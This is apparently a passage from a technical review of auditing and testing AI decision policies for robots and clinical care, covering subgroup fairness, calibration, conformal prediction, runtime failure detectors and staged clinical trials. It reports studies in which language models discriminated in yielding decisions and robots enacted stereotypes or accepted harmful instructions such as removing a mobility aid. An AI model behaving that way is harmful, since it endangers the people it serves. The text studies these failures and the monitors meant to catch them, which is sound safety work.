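Developers often respond to a performance gap between groups by collecting more data. Tan, Shen and Chen tested this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), using predictors for intensive care, not treatment policies. They trained each model on 1,000 patients from one of 12 American hospitals, then added 1,000 from another hospital. On average, the best choice of extra data raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points and the worst lowered it by 4.1. At one hospital, adding data from any other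 hospital improved overall accuracy but usually made predictions worse for patients recorded as "Other".

Choosing a hospital with more patients from the affected group, or one with similar patients, didn't reliably help. Tan and colleagues recommend both choosing data carefully and recalibrating the model's probabilities. But when they recalibrated, the worst choice of data lowered accuracy for "Other" patients by 13.0 points, compared with 3.4 without recalibration.

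Small groups make some of these results uncertain too. In a second test, which predicted deaths in a Boston hospital, adding data on emergency admissions to a model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points. The urgent data included only 17 Black patients, so one patient can change the group's accuracy by almost 6 points. Developers should repeat the whole audit after adding data, with enough people in each group to see whether the change helped.

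### Whom a robot's cameras miss

Most robot audits test only part of a system. These are the main ones discussed here:

| Audit | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian detection | Perception only, on single images |
| Facial landmarks | Perception only |
| Pedestrian yielding (FairYield) | One decision, from a written scene or single image |
| Language models for robots | Written answers about robot tasks |
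| Robots and stereotypes | A whole manipulation method, in simulation |

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, so they missed children almost twice as often. The abstract of the journal version, *Bias behind the Wheel* (2025), describes the same gap as "20.14% higher", meaning percentage points. At night, the detectors missed 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults. The test included only 591 labelled children, but the gap appeared in every detector.

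On average, the detectors missed 30.2% of light-skinned pedestrians and 29.7% of dark-skinned ones, which is not a significant difference. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a study by Li and colleagues, apparently an earlier version of this one, as finding that detectors were more likely to miss people with darker skin. It also cites another study that found more accurate detection of people with light skin. The revised result comes from these eight detectors and these images, so it may not hold for others.

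A car that misses a child in one image may still avoid hitting the child, because its cameras take many images and it may have other sensors. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because a child who appears small in one image will probably appear small in the next. To find out how often a missed child leads to a collision, a tester has to run the whole driving system.

Size may also explain why the detectors missed so many children. An auditor could compare children and adults who take up the same number of pixels to see whether the gap shrinks. *Auditing Demographic Bias in Facial Landmark Detection for Fair Human-Robot Interaction* (Parte, Valle and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of adjustment for software that locates points on a face, such as the corners of the eyes, which robots use to interpret expressions. Accounting for head position and image resolution removed the differences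 by gender and race, but errors were still larger for older people. That matters for care robots, as does the finding in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* that such software performed differently on people with dementia, even after retraining.

The adjusted result helps an engineer find the cause of a miss, and might suggest a fix such as a higher-resolution camera. The unadjusted result shows who is at risk now. Even if size fully explains why children are missed, they are still small and therefore still at risk.

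### Decisions based on who someone is

A system can detect everyone equally well and still treat them differently. For their FairYield benchmark, Yoldas and colleagues wrote descriptions of 3,157 traffic scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, then varied only how they described the pedestrian. The language model Qwen-3 chose to stop for 92% of pedestrians when the scene didn't mention gender, but for only 61% of those described as female and 10% of those described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and for almost all others. GPT-4o's stopping rates differed only slightly between groups. All of these models are well behind the best current ones, so the exact rates matter less than the test, which developers can repeat on any model.

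The image tests are harder to interpret, because no two photographs differ only in the pedestrian. The researchers selected images for which a model's output stated that the person wanted to cross and the car had to stop. They then asked the model separately whether the car should stop, and had it classify the person's characteristics. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7% of people it labelled as fair-skinned and none of those it labelled as dark-skinned. Other differences between the scenes may explain this gap. The low rates are a more serious problem, because they show that the model contradicted itself in most cases for every group.

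Removing personal details is one possible remedy, as the models tended to stop more often without them. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) similarly proposes privacy protections for a robot that assigns tasks to staff. But removing personal details doesn't always work. The predictors that Roy and colleagues tested never received race, income or insurance as inputs, yet the gaps arose through related measurements.

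For some tasks, no distribution of outcomes across groups is acceptable. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) gave a simulated robot blocks with pictures of faces and told it, for example, to pack "the criminal block" in a box. The robot used CLIP, a model that matches images to text. In the example they describe, it packed the block showing a Black man first and then one showing a White man. It was also less likely to choose women than men as doctors. A face can't show that someone is a criminal, so packing Black and White faces equally often would remove the disparity without making the task acceptable. The researchers suggest that the robot should stop and refuse, and by their measures a robot that never moved did better than the one they tested.

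In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested language models on tasks such as rescue and help at home. Some models labelled as untrustworthy people described as "mute" but not people described as "able-bodied". Models also accepted harmful instructions, including instructions to take away someone's mobility aid. Even if a robot obeyed that instruction equally often for every racial group, it would harm only people who need mobility aids.

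### Equal results or a better worst result

Researchers disagree about what a developer should aim for after finding a performance gap between groups. One goal is equal performance. Another, called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, is the best possible result for the worst-off group. *Fair navigation planning* (2020) defines versions of both for humanitarian robots. Its equality rule, *demographic parity*, requires that a person's chance of being on the robot's path not depend on their group. A robot that reaches nobody satisfies this rule. It fails the Rawlsian rule, which requires the robot to maximise that chance for the group it is least likely to reach.

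The objection to equalising is that it can lower performance for some people without helping anyone, which philosophers call *levelling down*. Three of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested show how this could affect a choice between systems:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 points |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 points |
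| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 points |

A developer who chose the detector with the smallest gap between its miss rates for children and adults would pick CSP, which missed almost twice as many children as Faster R-CNN and seven times as many adults. Raising Faster R-CNN's miss rate for adults to 26.1%, its rate for children, would also close the gap, but it would not make children any safer.

Defenders of equality can reply that developers don't have to close a gap that way, and that a large gap shows where they should put more work. The Rawlsian rule also sets no requirement for how the other groups compare, as long as the worst-off group does as well as possible. When groups compete for a fixed resource, equality and the Rawlsian rule can lead to the same choice. In the home-visit example, both favour preventing ten admissions in each group, even though another split would prevent five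 more in total.

Small samples also make the worst-off group hard to identify. If a policy fails 10% of people in each of 20 groups, and the audit tests 50 people from each, the worst group will typically have about nine failures, or 18%, by chance alone. A developer who retrained the policy to help that group would be responding to noise. Testing more people from that group first would show whether the problem is real. In the meantime, the developer can require the upper confidence bound on each group's failure rate to stay below a fixed limit.

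## Measuring and calibrating a policy's uncertainty

An audit can show which groups a policy fails, but a doctor also needs to know whether the next recommendation is likely to be wrong for a particular patient. If the policy's stated confidence were reliable, staff could take over the low-confidence decisions and leave the rest to the policy. That confidence is also a prediction, so it needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

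### Noise, thin data and unfamiliar conditions

Suppose a model predicts that a septic patient has an 80% chance of survival. If it learned this from thousands of similar patients, the remaining uncertainty is mostly *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from variation the recorded measurements can't explain, and more records of the same kind would not remove it. If it learned this from only five similar patients, four of whom survived, the 95% interval for the survival rate runs from 28% to 99.5%. This uncertainty is *epistemic*, and more records would narrow it.

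The patient may also be unlike anyone in the archive, such as a pregnant woman at a hospital that used to send its pregnant patients elsewhere. A network still produces an estimate for her, possibly with high confidence. Adding more of the hospital's old records would not help, because they leave out the same patients.

The right response to a policy's uncertainty depends on the cause. If the policy is uncertain because its data included few pregnant women with sepsis, a doctor who has treated such patients may well improve on its choice. Handing the decision to a doctor helps much less when the uncertainty comes from noise, because she can't predict the outcome either unless she can see something that the records leave out.

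### Comparing confidence with results

A policy is calibrated if it succeeds in about 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. A *reliability diagram* checks this by grouping cases with similar confidence and plotting each group's average confidence against its actual success rate. In a calibrated system, the points lie on the diagonal. Here are invented results for 1,000 runs of a robot arm:

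| Stated confidence | Runs | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 0 points |
| 40% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 10 points |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of runs in each group:

0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 points

This average doesn't show which errors are dangerous. The 10-point gap comes from too little confidence, which only leads to unnecessary checks. The 5-point gap means the arm fails twice as often as its confidence implies (10% instead of 5%) in runs that nobody would think of supervising.

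If an arm always reported its overall success rate of 78%, its calibration error would be zero, but its reports would not show which attempts were more likely to fail. The *Brier score* penalises this lack of discrimination. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower is better. The forecasts in the table score 0.150, and the constant forecast scores 0.172.

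Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured the calibration of four of these models in simulation, with 500 trials for each set of ten tasks. They used the average probability that a model gave to its chosen action as its confidence in completing the task. These are different quantities, and the difference showed in how calibration changed during a task. It improved until about halfway through, then levelled off or got worse. A model can still give a high probability to its next movement after a failure that makes the task impossible to complete.

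Developers can often correct poor calibration without retraining the policy. *Platt scaling* uses held-out results to fit an S-shaped curve that converts the policy's confidence scores into more accurate probabilities. Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate curve for each part of the action, such as wrist rotation or the gripper, and reduced the calibration error by almost 20% in some cases. They tested only simulated tasks like those used to train the models, so the results don't show how well calibrated the models would be on a real robot or in unfamiliar surroundings.

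### Asking several models

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same job, usually from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where training data are plentiful. Suppose five of them predict survival chances of 78%, 79%, 80%, 81% and 82% for one patient, and 40%, 60%, 73%, 85% and 92% for another. The averages are 80% and 70%, but the second patient's prediction depends heavily on which model the hospital trained, which is a reason to call a doctor.

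Agreement among models is weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable than disagreement is that it is uncertain. Five models trained on the same records share the same hidden confounding and may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Zollo and Zemel tried a version that needs only one model. They reworded each instruction in 20 ways, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl", and averaged the model's confidence across the wordings. This cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. The other three models improved less, and one of them got slightly worse on two of the four measures.

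An ensemble should also have to outperform a simpler monitor. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained five networks to predict a simulated arm's next movement and used surprising movements as a sign of coming failure. It measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a monitor ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. The ensemble's AUC was only 0.002 higher than a simple linear model's, a difference that could be due to chance.

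### Conformal prediction, step by step

*Conformal prediction* turns any model's predictions into ranges that contain the true value at a chosen rate. For example, a hospital could use it to get ranges that contain a patient's blood pressure an hour after a dose change 90% of the time.

1. The hospital sets aside 99 patients whom the model did not train on.
2. It runs the model on each of them and records the size of the error. These errors are the *calibration scores*.
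3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say this is 12 mmHg.
4. For a new patient, it adds and subtracts 12. A prediction of 70 becomes a range of 58 to 82.

With n scores and a permitted miss rate of ε, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no larger than the threshold. This holds regardless of how the model works or how good it is, but a poor model produces a wide range.

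A 90% target requires at least nine scores, and a 99.9% target requires at least 999. With fewer, the rank given by the formula is higher than the number of scores, so the only valid range is unlimited. The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of 99 patients the hospital might have drawn. For any one set, the true coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%.

### Why one long episode is not enough data

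The ranking argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change the probability of the values observed. Patients drawn at random from the same hospital satisfy this, but 99 consecutive hours from one patient do not. If the model overestimates her blood pressure at noon, it will probably overestimate it at one o'clock too. Her 99 errors are therefore little guide to the errors for other patients. The policy's own doses also change the conditions in which it makes later predictions.

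Drawing one random hour from each of 99 patients would solve part of this problem, but the coverage would hold only for a random hour of a new patient's stay. If each of 18 dosing steps had 90% coverage and the misses were independent, all 18 ranges would be right for only 15% of patients.

The hospital can fix this by calibrating on whole episodes. It finds the largest error in each of 99 patients' stays and uses the 90th smallest of those 99 errors as the threshold. For a new patient, there is a 90% chance that every range during the stay will contain the true value. These ranges are wider because the threshold is based on each patient's largest error. The calibration episodes must come from the policy that the hospital intends to use, so it has to collect new ones after any retraining.

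### Ninety per cent overall, fifty for some

Coverage is an average over people as well. If the ranges are right for only 50% of one tenth of the patients and for 94.4% of the others, overall coverage is

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 94.4% = 90%

The guarantee holds across all patients, but the ranges for the 10% with kidney disease are right only about half the time. This could happen if the model makes larger errors for these patients, because the other 90% largely determine the threshold.

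A hospital can instead set a separate threshold for each group, using only that group's scores. Each group then gets 90% coverage, but the method needs much more data. To get 99 scores from a group that makes up a tenth of patients, the hospital needs about 990 patients. Nine scores from a group are enough for a finite range, but one time in 20 the true coverage would be below 72%.

Separate thresholds also don't make the model more accurate. The ranges for patients with kidney disease would contain the true value as often as claimed, but they would be wider, and a policy that calls a doctor whenever the range is wide would call one for these patients more often. If doctors are slow to come, these patients will wait longest.

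### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, the best-known early use of conformal prediction on robots. It is designed for robots that use a language model to plan. The model lists possible next steps and gives each one a probability, and the robot asks for help if more than one step is above a cut-off set by calibration. For example, if someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, the model might give the plastic bowl 55% and the metal one 35%. The robot would ask which bowl the person means if the cut-off were 25%, but would heat the plastic one without asking if it were 40%. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences, using the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct step in each sequence.

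In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. In a different task, switching to a weaker language model raised the share of trials with a request for help from 67% to 86%, while planning success still met its target. A robot can therefore meet a conformal guarantee even with a poor model, because people make up for the model's mistakes.

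The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that people answer correctly. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose an acceptable plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks, because it could still fail to carry out a good plan.

### Detecting failures while the robot moves

A *runtime failure detector* monitors a policy as it acts and raises an alarm if the run seems likely to fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector that combines two warning signs. One is a series of camera images unlike those from successful runs. The other is high *action entropy*, which means that repeated samples of the policy's next movements are scattered instead of grouped around a few clear alternatives. Two clear alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, are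 not a warning sign.

Römer and colleagues tested several alarm rules on five tasks, two of them on real robots:

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs, separate threshold for each moment | 91% | 35% |
| Both signs, conformal band over the whole run | 72% | 16% |
| Both signs, one constant conformal threshold | 59% | 13% |
| Either sign, separate threshold for each moment | 100% | 95% |

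The rule in the top row had the best overall score, but the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to it because it calibrates each moment separately rather than the run as a whole. The two conformal rules also missed their target false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%. Some of the test runs had altered objects or starting positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also used the same successful runs to train the image detector and set its threshold, which can make new runs look more unusual than they are.

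Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Agia notes that a guarantee about missed failures would require a calibration set of failed runs. Collecting those runs near people would be risky.

If a robot arm made 1,000 attempts a day and failed at 2% of them, the best-scoring rule would catch about 18 of the 20 failures. It would also interrupt about 340 successful attempts, so only about one alarm in 20 would be correct.

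*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) uses failed runs to train a small network that predicts failure from the internal signals of a vision-language-action model. It sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction over whole successful runs. In simulation, the detector's AUC was 0.78 on new tasks, compared with 0.81 on tasks it had trained on. In the paper's examples from a real robot arm, the detector raised alarms after the policy had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper.

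### When conditions change

Detectors matter most in unfamiliar conditions, where calibration is also least reliable. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) built a monitor modelled on SAFE and set its threshold to give false alarms on 5% of successful runs. On simulated tasks held back for testing, the false alarm rate was 26.5%.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare such a detector for change. They added runs with clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions to both its training and its calibration data. They then tested it on a real arm with new objects, new tasks and different lighting. Their measure was the *F1 score*, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are real:

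| Detector | F1 with the π0 model | F1 with the π0-FAST model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| An alarm on every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The extra data helped with both models. With π0, however, both detectors did worse than an alarm that is always on, which scores well here because more than half of the runs failed. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under changes unlike the ones they added.

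### A clock that predicts failure

Li and colleagues replaced the detector with a clock that uses no sensors and raises an alarm after a set number of steps. On one of FIPER's simulated tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into place, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 71% for FIPER. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. The clock did at least as well as FIPER on four of the five tasks.

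The clock works because a successful run ends when the task is done, while a failed one usually continues to the time limit, so a run that is still going late has probably failed. Li and colleagues confirmed this with 816 new simulated episodes. The clock's balanced accuracy was 96.5% when episodes stopped at success, but 50%, no better than guessing, when every episode ran for the same length of time.

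A late alarm does little to protect someone standing beside the robot arm. On a measure that rewards early detection, the clock never did significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on two tasks. But among runs still going a quarter of the way through, FIPER's balanced accuracy was only 53% to 67% on the four tasks with enough data. In a separate test of 1,248 simulated episodes, adding camera images to a monitor that already used the robot's position and actions raised its AUC by 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum useful gain. Developers should therefore compare any detector with a clock and report how early its alarms come.

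### A range for one patient's outcome

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new treatment policy's average outcome. An insulin policy with a predicted average glucose of 140 mg/dL might keep every patient near 140, or it might leave half at 60, which is dangerously low, and half at 220. *Conformal off-policy prediction* instead gives a range for the next patient's outcome under the new policy.

For a single decision, the analyst can use the patients who happened to receive the dose the policy would have chosen. Suppose 99 of 1,000 patients did. A model predicts each one's glucose, and the 90th smallest error, say 35 mg/dL, becomes the margin on either side of a new prediction. If the model predicts 140 mg/dL for a new patient under the policy's dose, the range is 105 to 175. A range extending below 54 would be a reason to call a doctor.

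This simple version works if clinicians were equally likely to give every patient the policy's dose. Usually they were not, so the analyst has to weight the scores. A patient who had a 10% chance of receiving that dose counts five times as much as one who had a 50% chance. The threshold is then the weighted 90th percentile of the scores, adjusted for the new patient's own weight.

These weights have the same problems as importance sampling, and hidden confounding can still bias the result. In the earlier example with ten decisions, only about one patient in 1,000 matched the policy throughout, so 1,000 patients would provide about one matching score, which is too few for a finite 90% range. The method is therefore more promising for a single dose than for a whole stay in intensive care. None of the studies of treatment policies described here reports such ranges for real patients. The Medicaid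 policy HACO uses conformal prediction only to set its risk threshold.

### Acting on uncertainty

A warning prevents harm only if it changes what happens next, and each possible response has its own risks:

| Response | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | The dosing policy leaves the next dose to a doctor | The doctor is with another patient, and treatment waits |
| Ask | The robot asks which bowl to heat | The person answers without looking |
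| Slow down | The arm moves at half speed near a hand | The hand moves faster than the arm can react |
| Stop | The arm freezes | The arm traps the hand it has just touched |

A test has to cover the policy, the alarm that flags its uncertain decisions, and how people respond to the alarm. Suppose a dosing policy is wrong in 2% of 900 confident decisions and 20% of 100 uncertain ones, which makes 38 errors. If doctors take over the uncertain decisions and are wrong in 10% of them, the total falls to 28. If constant interruptions make the doctors careless and they are wrong in 25%, the total rises to 43, which is worse than having no alarm. Only a study with real clinicians can show which error rate is more realistic.

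False alarms waste time on robots too. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms would cancel the time saved by detecting failures, if every alarm stopped the run and reset the task. In one of their simulated settings, the policy failed in 137 of every 1,000 episodes, and a reset took as long as ten typical successful runs. A perfect detector that stopped every failure at once would save about 31 resets' worth of time. Each false alarm would waste about 1.24 resets' worth, since the robot also has to start again, so 25 false alarms, or 2.9% of the successful runs, would cancel the savings. Across their two main settings, the limit was between 2.0% and 3.3%. A real monitor that checked for lack of progress had false alarms on about 7% of successful runs in both settings, so it wasted more time than it saved.

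That calculation counts only time and resets. Suppose one failure in 100 injured someone, an immediate stop would prevent the injury, and the factory counted an injury as 100 resets. The factory could then accept false alarms from the perfect detector on about 14% of successful runs. The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on the harm that a stop prevents, so a developer can't choose it from the detector's accuracy alone.

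Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also went back to saved moments in failed episodes and tried different responses. In 14 of 66 failures of one policy, there was at least one moment from which the policy had a 50% or better chance of succeeding if it carried on. When the robot could also pause, release the object and back away before continuing, that number rose to 34. On a deliberately weakened version of the policy, the same manoeuvre made recovery less likely. In more than half of the episodes where the comparison was possible, each monitor's alarm came after the last moment from which carrying on could still have worked.

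These were simulated arms on a table, where stopping is fairly safe. A humanoid that cuts power to its motors in mid-stride falls over, possibly onto someone, so its safe response might be to take another step and then crouch. A patient who depends on a vasopressor can lose blood pressure within minutes if the infusion stops. Holding the last dose and calling a nurse is usually safer, but that dose may be what triggered the alarm. Pausing insulin protects a patient whose glucose is falling, but becomes dangerous in type 1 diabetes if the pause lasts for hours.

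Developers can test the fallback in a simulator by triggering the alarm at random moments and at the worst moments, such as when the robot has one foot in the air or just after a large change in dose. They should count the falls, or the minutes of low blood pressure, that follow. None of the detector studies described here tested stopping a walking robot or a drug infusion.

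## Studies with clinicians and patients before full use

A hospital that has tested a dosing policy on past records and in simulation still doesn't know whether the policy will run properly on live data, how doctors will respond to its advice, or what will happen to patients if they follow it. It can find out in stages:

| Stage | What patients receive | What the stage adds | What remains unknown |
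|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Usual care | Whether the data feeds work and the recommendations look sensible | What following the recommendations would do |
| Simulated ward | Nothing, as the patient is a mannequin | How doctors respond to good and bad advice | Whether they respond the same way on a busy shift |
| Limited advice | Care from doctors who can see the recommendations | Whether the system is usable on a ward | Whether patients do better |
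| Randomised trial | Care with or without the policy, decided by chance | The average effect on patients | Rare harms and long-term effects |

The AI Clinician has undergone some of the testing needed before full use. Its developers first went back to the Boston records to check the policy for dangerous doses.

### Defining a dangerous dose

Nobody knows the best dose for each septic patient, but some doses are clearly risky. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazardous decisions. They then counted how often clinicians had made each one when the situation arose:

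| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no treatment for low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 54% |
| The maximum fluid dose despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

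Clinicians made at least one of these hazardous decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. After Festor and colleagues retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, the number fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' total.

A penalty makes the policy less likely to recommend a dangerous dose but doesn't forbid it, and the retrained version still recommended one at 1.9% of points. A fixed rule that blocked the maximum vasopressor dose at high blood pressure would eliminate the second hazard, but it would also block that dose for patients who need high blood pressure, such as some people with brain injuries.

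The definitions may also count some reasonable decisions as hazardous. Clinicians left low blood pressure largely untreated more than half the time, and Festor and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well. A policy that treated all of those patients would look safer by this count, even if some of them didn't need the drugs.

### Running the policy without showing anyone

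A silent trial can reveal faults that tests on archived data miss. Suppose the archive lists each lactate result under the time a nurse drew the blood. On the ward, the result arrives 40 minutes later, so the live policy has to choose the noon dose without the result from blood drawn just before noon. Another hospital might record vasopressor doses in different units, which could make every patient's dose appear tiny or enormous.

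This kind of test is also called *shadow mode*. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in the British National Health Service (NHS). Radiologists could not see the system's outputs. Researchers reviewed the outputs afterwards and used the findings to adjust the system's settings and prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

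A silent trial can measure an X-ray system's accuracy well, but it reveals less about a dosing policy. Suppose the policy recommends doubling the vasopressor dose at noon, and the doctor, who can't see this, leaves the dose alone. At four o'clock the policy makes a recommendation for a patient who never received the dose it recommended at noon. The trial therefore tests single recommendations for patients whom doctors are treating in their own way, rather than a full course of the policy's treatment.

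The AI Clinician's silent trial, XP1, planned to enrol 15 intensive care patients at two NHS trusts, according to its registry entry, Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*. The entry for the next study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, states that off-duty intensive care doctors in XP1 reviewed batches of patient data with the names removed. These doctors were not treating the patients, so the recommendations could not affect their care.

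A trial with fifteen patients may be enough to expose a broken data feed. But even if none of them received a dangerous recommendation, the policy could still make one for up to 18% of patients.

### Dangerous advice on a simulated ward

Doctors are supposed to catch a policy's bad recommendations, and researchers can use simulations to test whether they do, without putting patients at risk. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six simulated patients with sepsis, choosing doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote all the recommendations and made two of the six dangerous, for example by sharply raising the vasopressor dose when blood pressure was already high.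 In a pilot, other doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*.

The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop each dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The study's headline figure of 92% for unsafe doses also includes cases where doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion. When the nurse tried to change doctors' minds about unsafe advice, she succeeded only 5% of the time.

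If 1% of a policy's recommendations were unsafe, every 10,000 recommendations would include 100 unsafe doses. Doctors who behaved like this would let 17 of those through and stop about 2,870 safe ones. Some of those refusals might be good decisions, since a safe dose is not always the best one, but patients would lose any benefit from the other safe doses that were stopped.

In practice, doctors might catch fewer unsafe doses than the doctors in the study did. A third of the recommendations in the study were unsafe, which gave the doctors reason to stay alert, and they were under no time pressure. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they used extreme doses, which are easier to notice.

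They also measured how far each doctor moved towards the advice:

(final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it. The score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Suppose a doctor plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute and moves a quarter of the way towards whatever the system recommends. Advice to give 0.14 raises the dose to 0.11, but advice to give 0.90 raises it to 0.30. An extreme recommendation may therefore influence even a doctor who would refuse to give that dose.

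### Advice at the bedside

XP2 was designed to run the AI Clinician live at the bedside in four London intensive care units, where doctors could see its recommendations. The planned 64 participants included both patients and doctors. The trial-listing site Syfrah (2023) lists the planned measurements, including how often the system failed to respond and how long it took. Doctors would also report whether the recommendation changed their prescription and whether they would intervene if a machine gave the dose automatically.

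The study has no comparison group, so it would show whether the system is usable but not whether the system helps patients. Imperial College London describes the study as preparation for a large randomised trial.

Published results are available for the safety check on past records and the simulated-ward study. As of December 2026, none appear to have been published for XP1 or XP2. XP1's registry entry still lists it as enrolling, although XP2's entry describes XP1 in the past tense. XP2 was due to finish in June 2023, but its entry was last updated in February 2023, and Syfrah lists its status as unknown.

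### What a randomised trial adds

Random assignment deals with hidden confounding, the main weakness of off-policy evaluation, but a trial needs many patients. It needs about 6,300 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 21% to 19%.

The design also has to keep the two groups separate. If the same doctors treat both, they may apply what they learn from the policy's advice to the comparison patients, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller. Assigning whole intensive care units to one group or the other avoids this, but patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. With 100 patients per unit and a correlation of just 0.01 between their outcomes, the trial would need about twice as many patients as one that assigned patients individually.

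Frost and colleagues' review showed that trials like this are scarce. For AI-guided fluid treatment, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes decision support as acceptable at this stage but says unsupervised use would require stronger evidence.

Insulin is easier to study because glucose responds within hours. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025), Ying, Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in Shanghai. For five days, 75 received insulin doses based on an AI system's recommendations, which doctors reviewed each morning. Senior endocrinologists chose the doses for the other 74.

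The main outcome was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, which was 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points in the system's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better. Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to count the system as *non-inferior* if the interval ruled out a loss of 6 points, or about 86 minutes a day. The result met this criterion but did not show that the system was better than the endocrinologists.

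No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, defined as glucose below 40 mg/dL or an episode that required another person's help. With 75 patients, the true rate under the system could still be as high as 3.9%. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of patients with readings below 54 mg/dL. The trial excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease and took place only on specialist diabetes wards, so the system might do worse with sicker patients elsewhere.

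The system works as a policy because it sets new doses each day from the latest readings. Ying and colleagues describe it as machine learning based on electronic health records. Their article doesn't specify whether it learned by predicting glucose, copying doctors' doses or maximising a reward, or how much it relies on fixed rules. The trial therefore can't be counted as evidence for reinforcement learning.

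Ying and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of d-Nav, an app that adjusts insulin every one to four weeks. Patients whose clinicians used it had better glucose control than those whose clinicians did not. Both of Festor's studies cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records, but a trial found possible harm in some settings. Although the alert is not a treatment policy, its trial suggests that good performance on past records does not rule out harm in clinical use.

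### Randomising the same person many times

A *micro-randomised trial* assigns each action at random, so the same person receives different actions at different times. It suits low-risk digital support, such as an app that encourages people to walk. Five times a day, the app might randomly send either a prompt or nothing, then count the person's steps over the next half hour. In a month, 40 people would provide 6,000 randomised comparison points. Researchers can compare steps after a prompt with steps after no prompt, and check whether prompts work better in the morning or lose their effect after a week.

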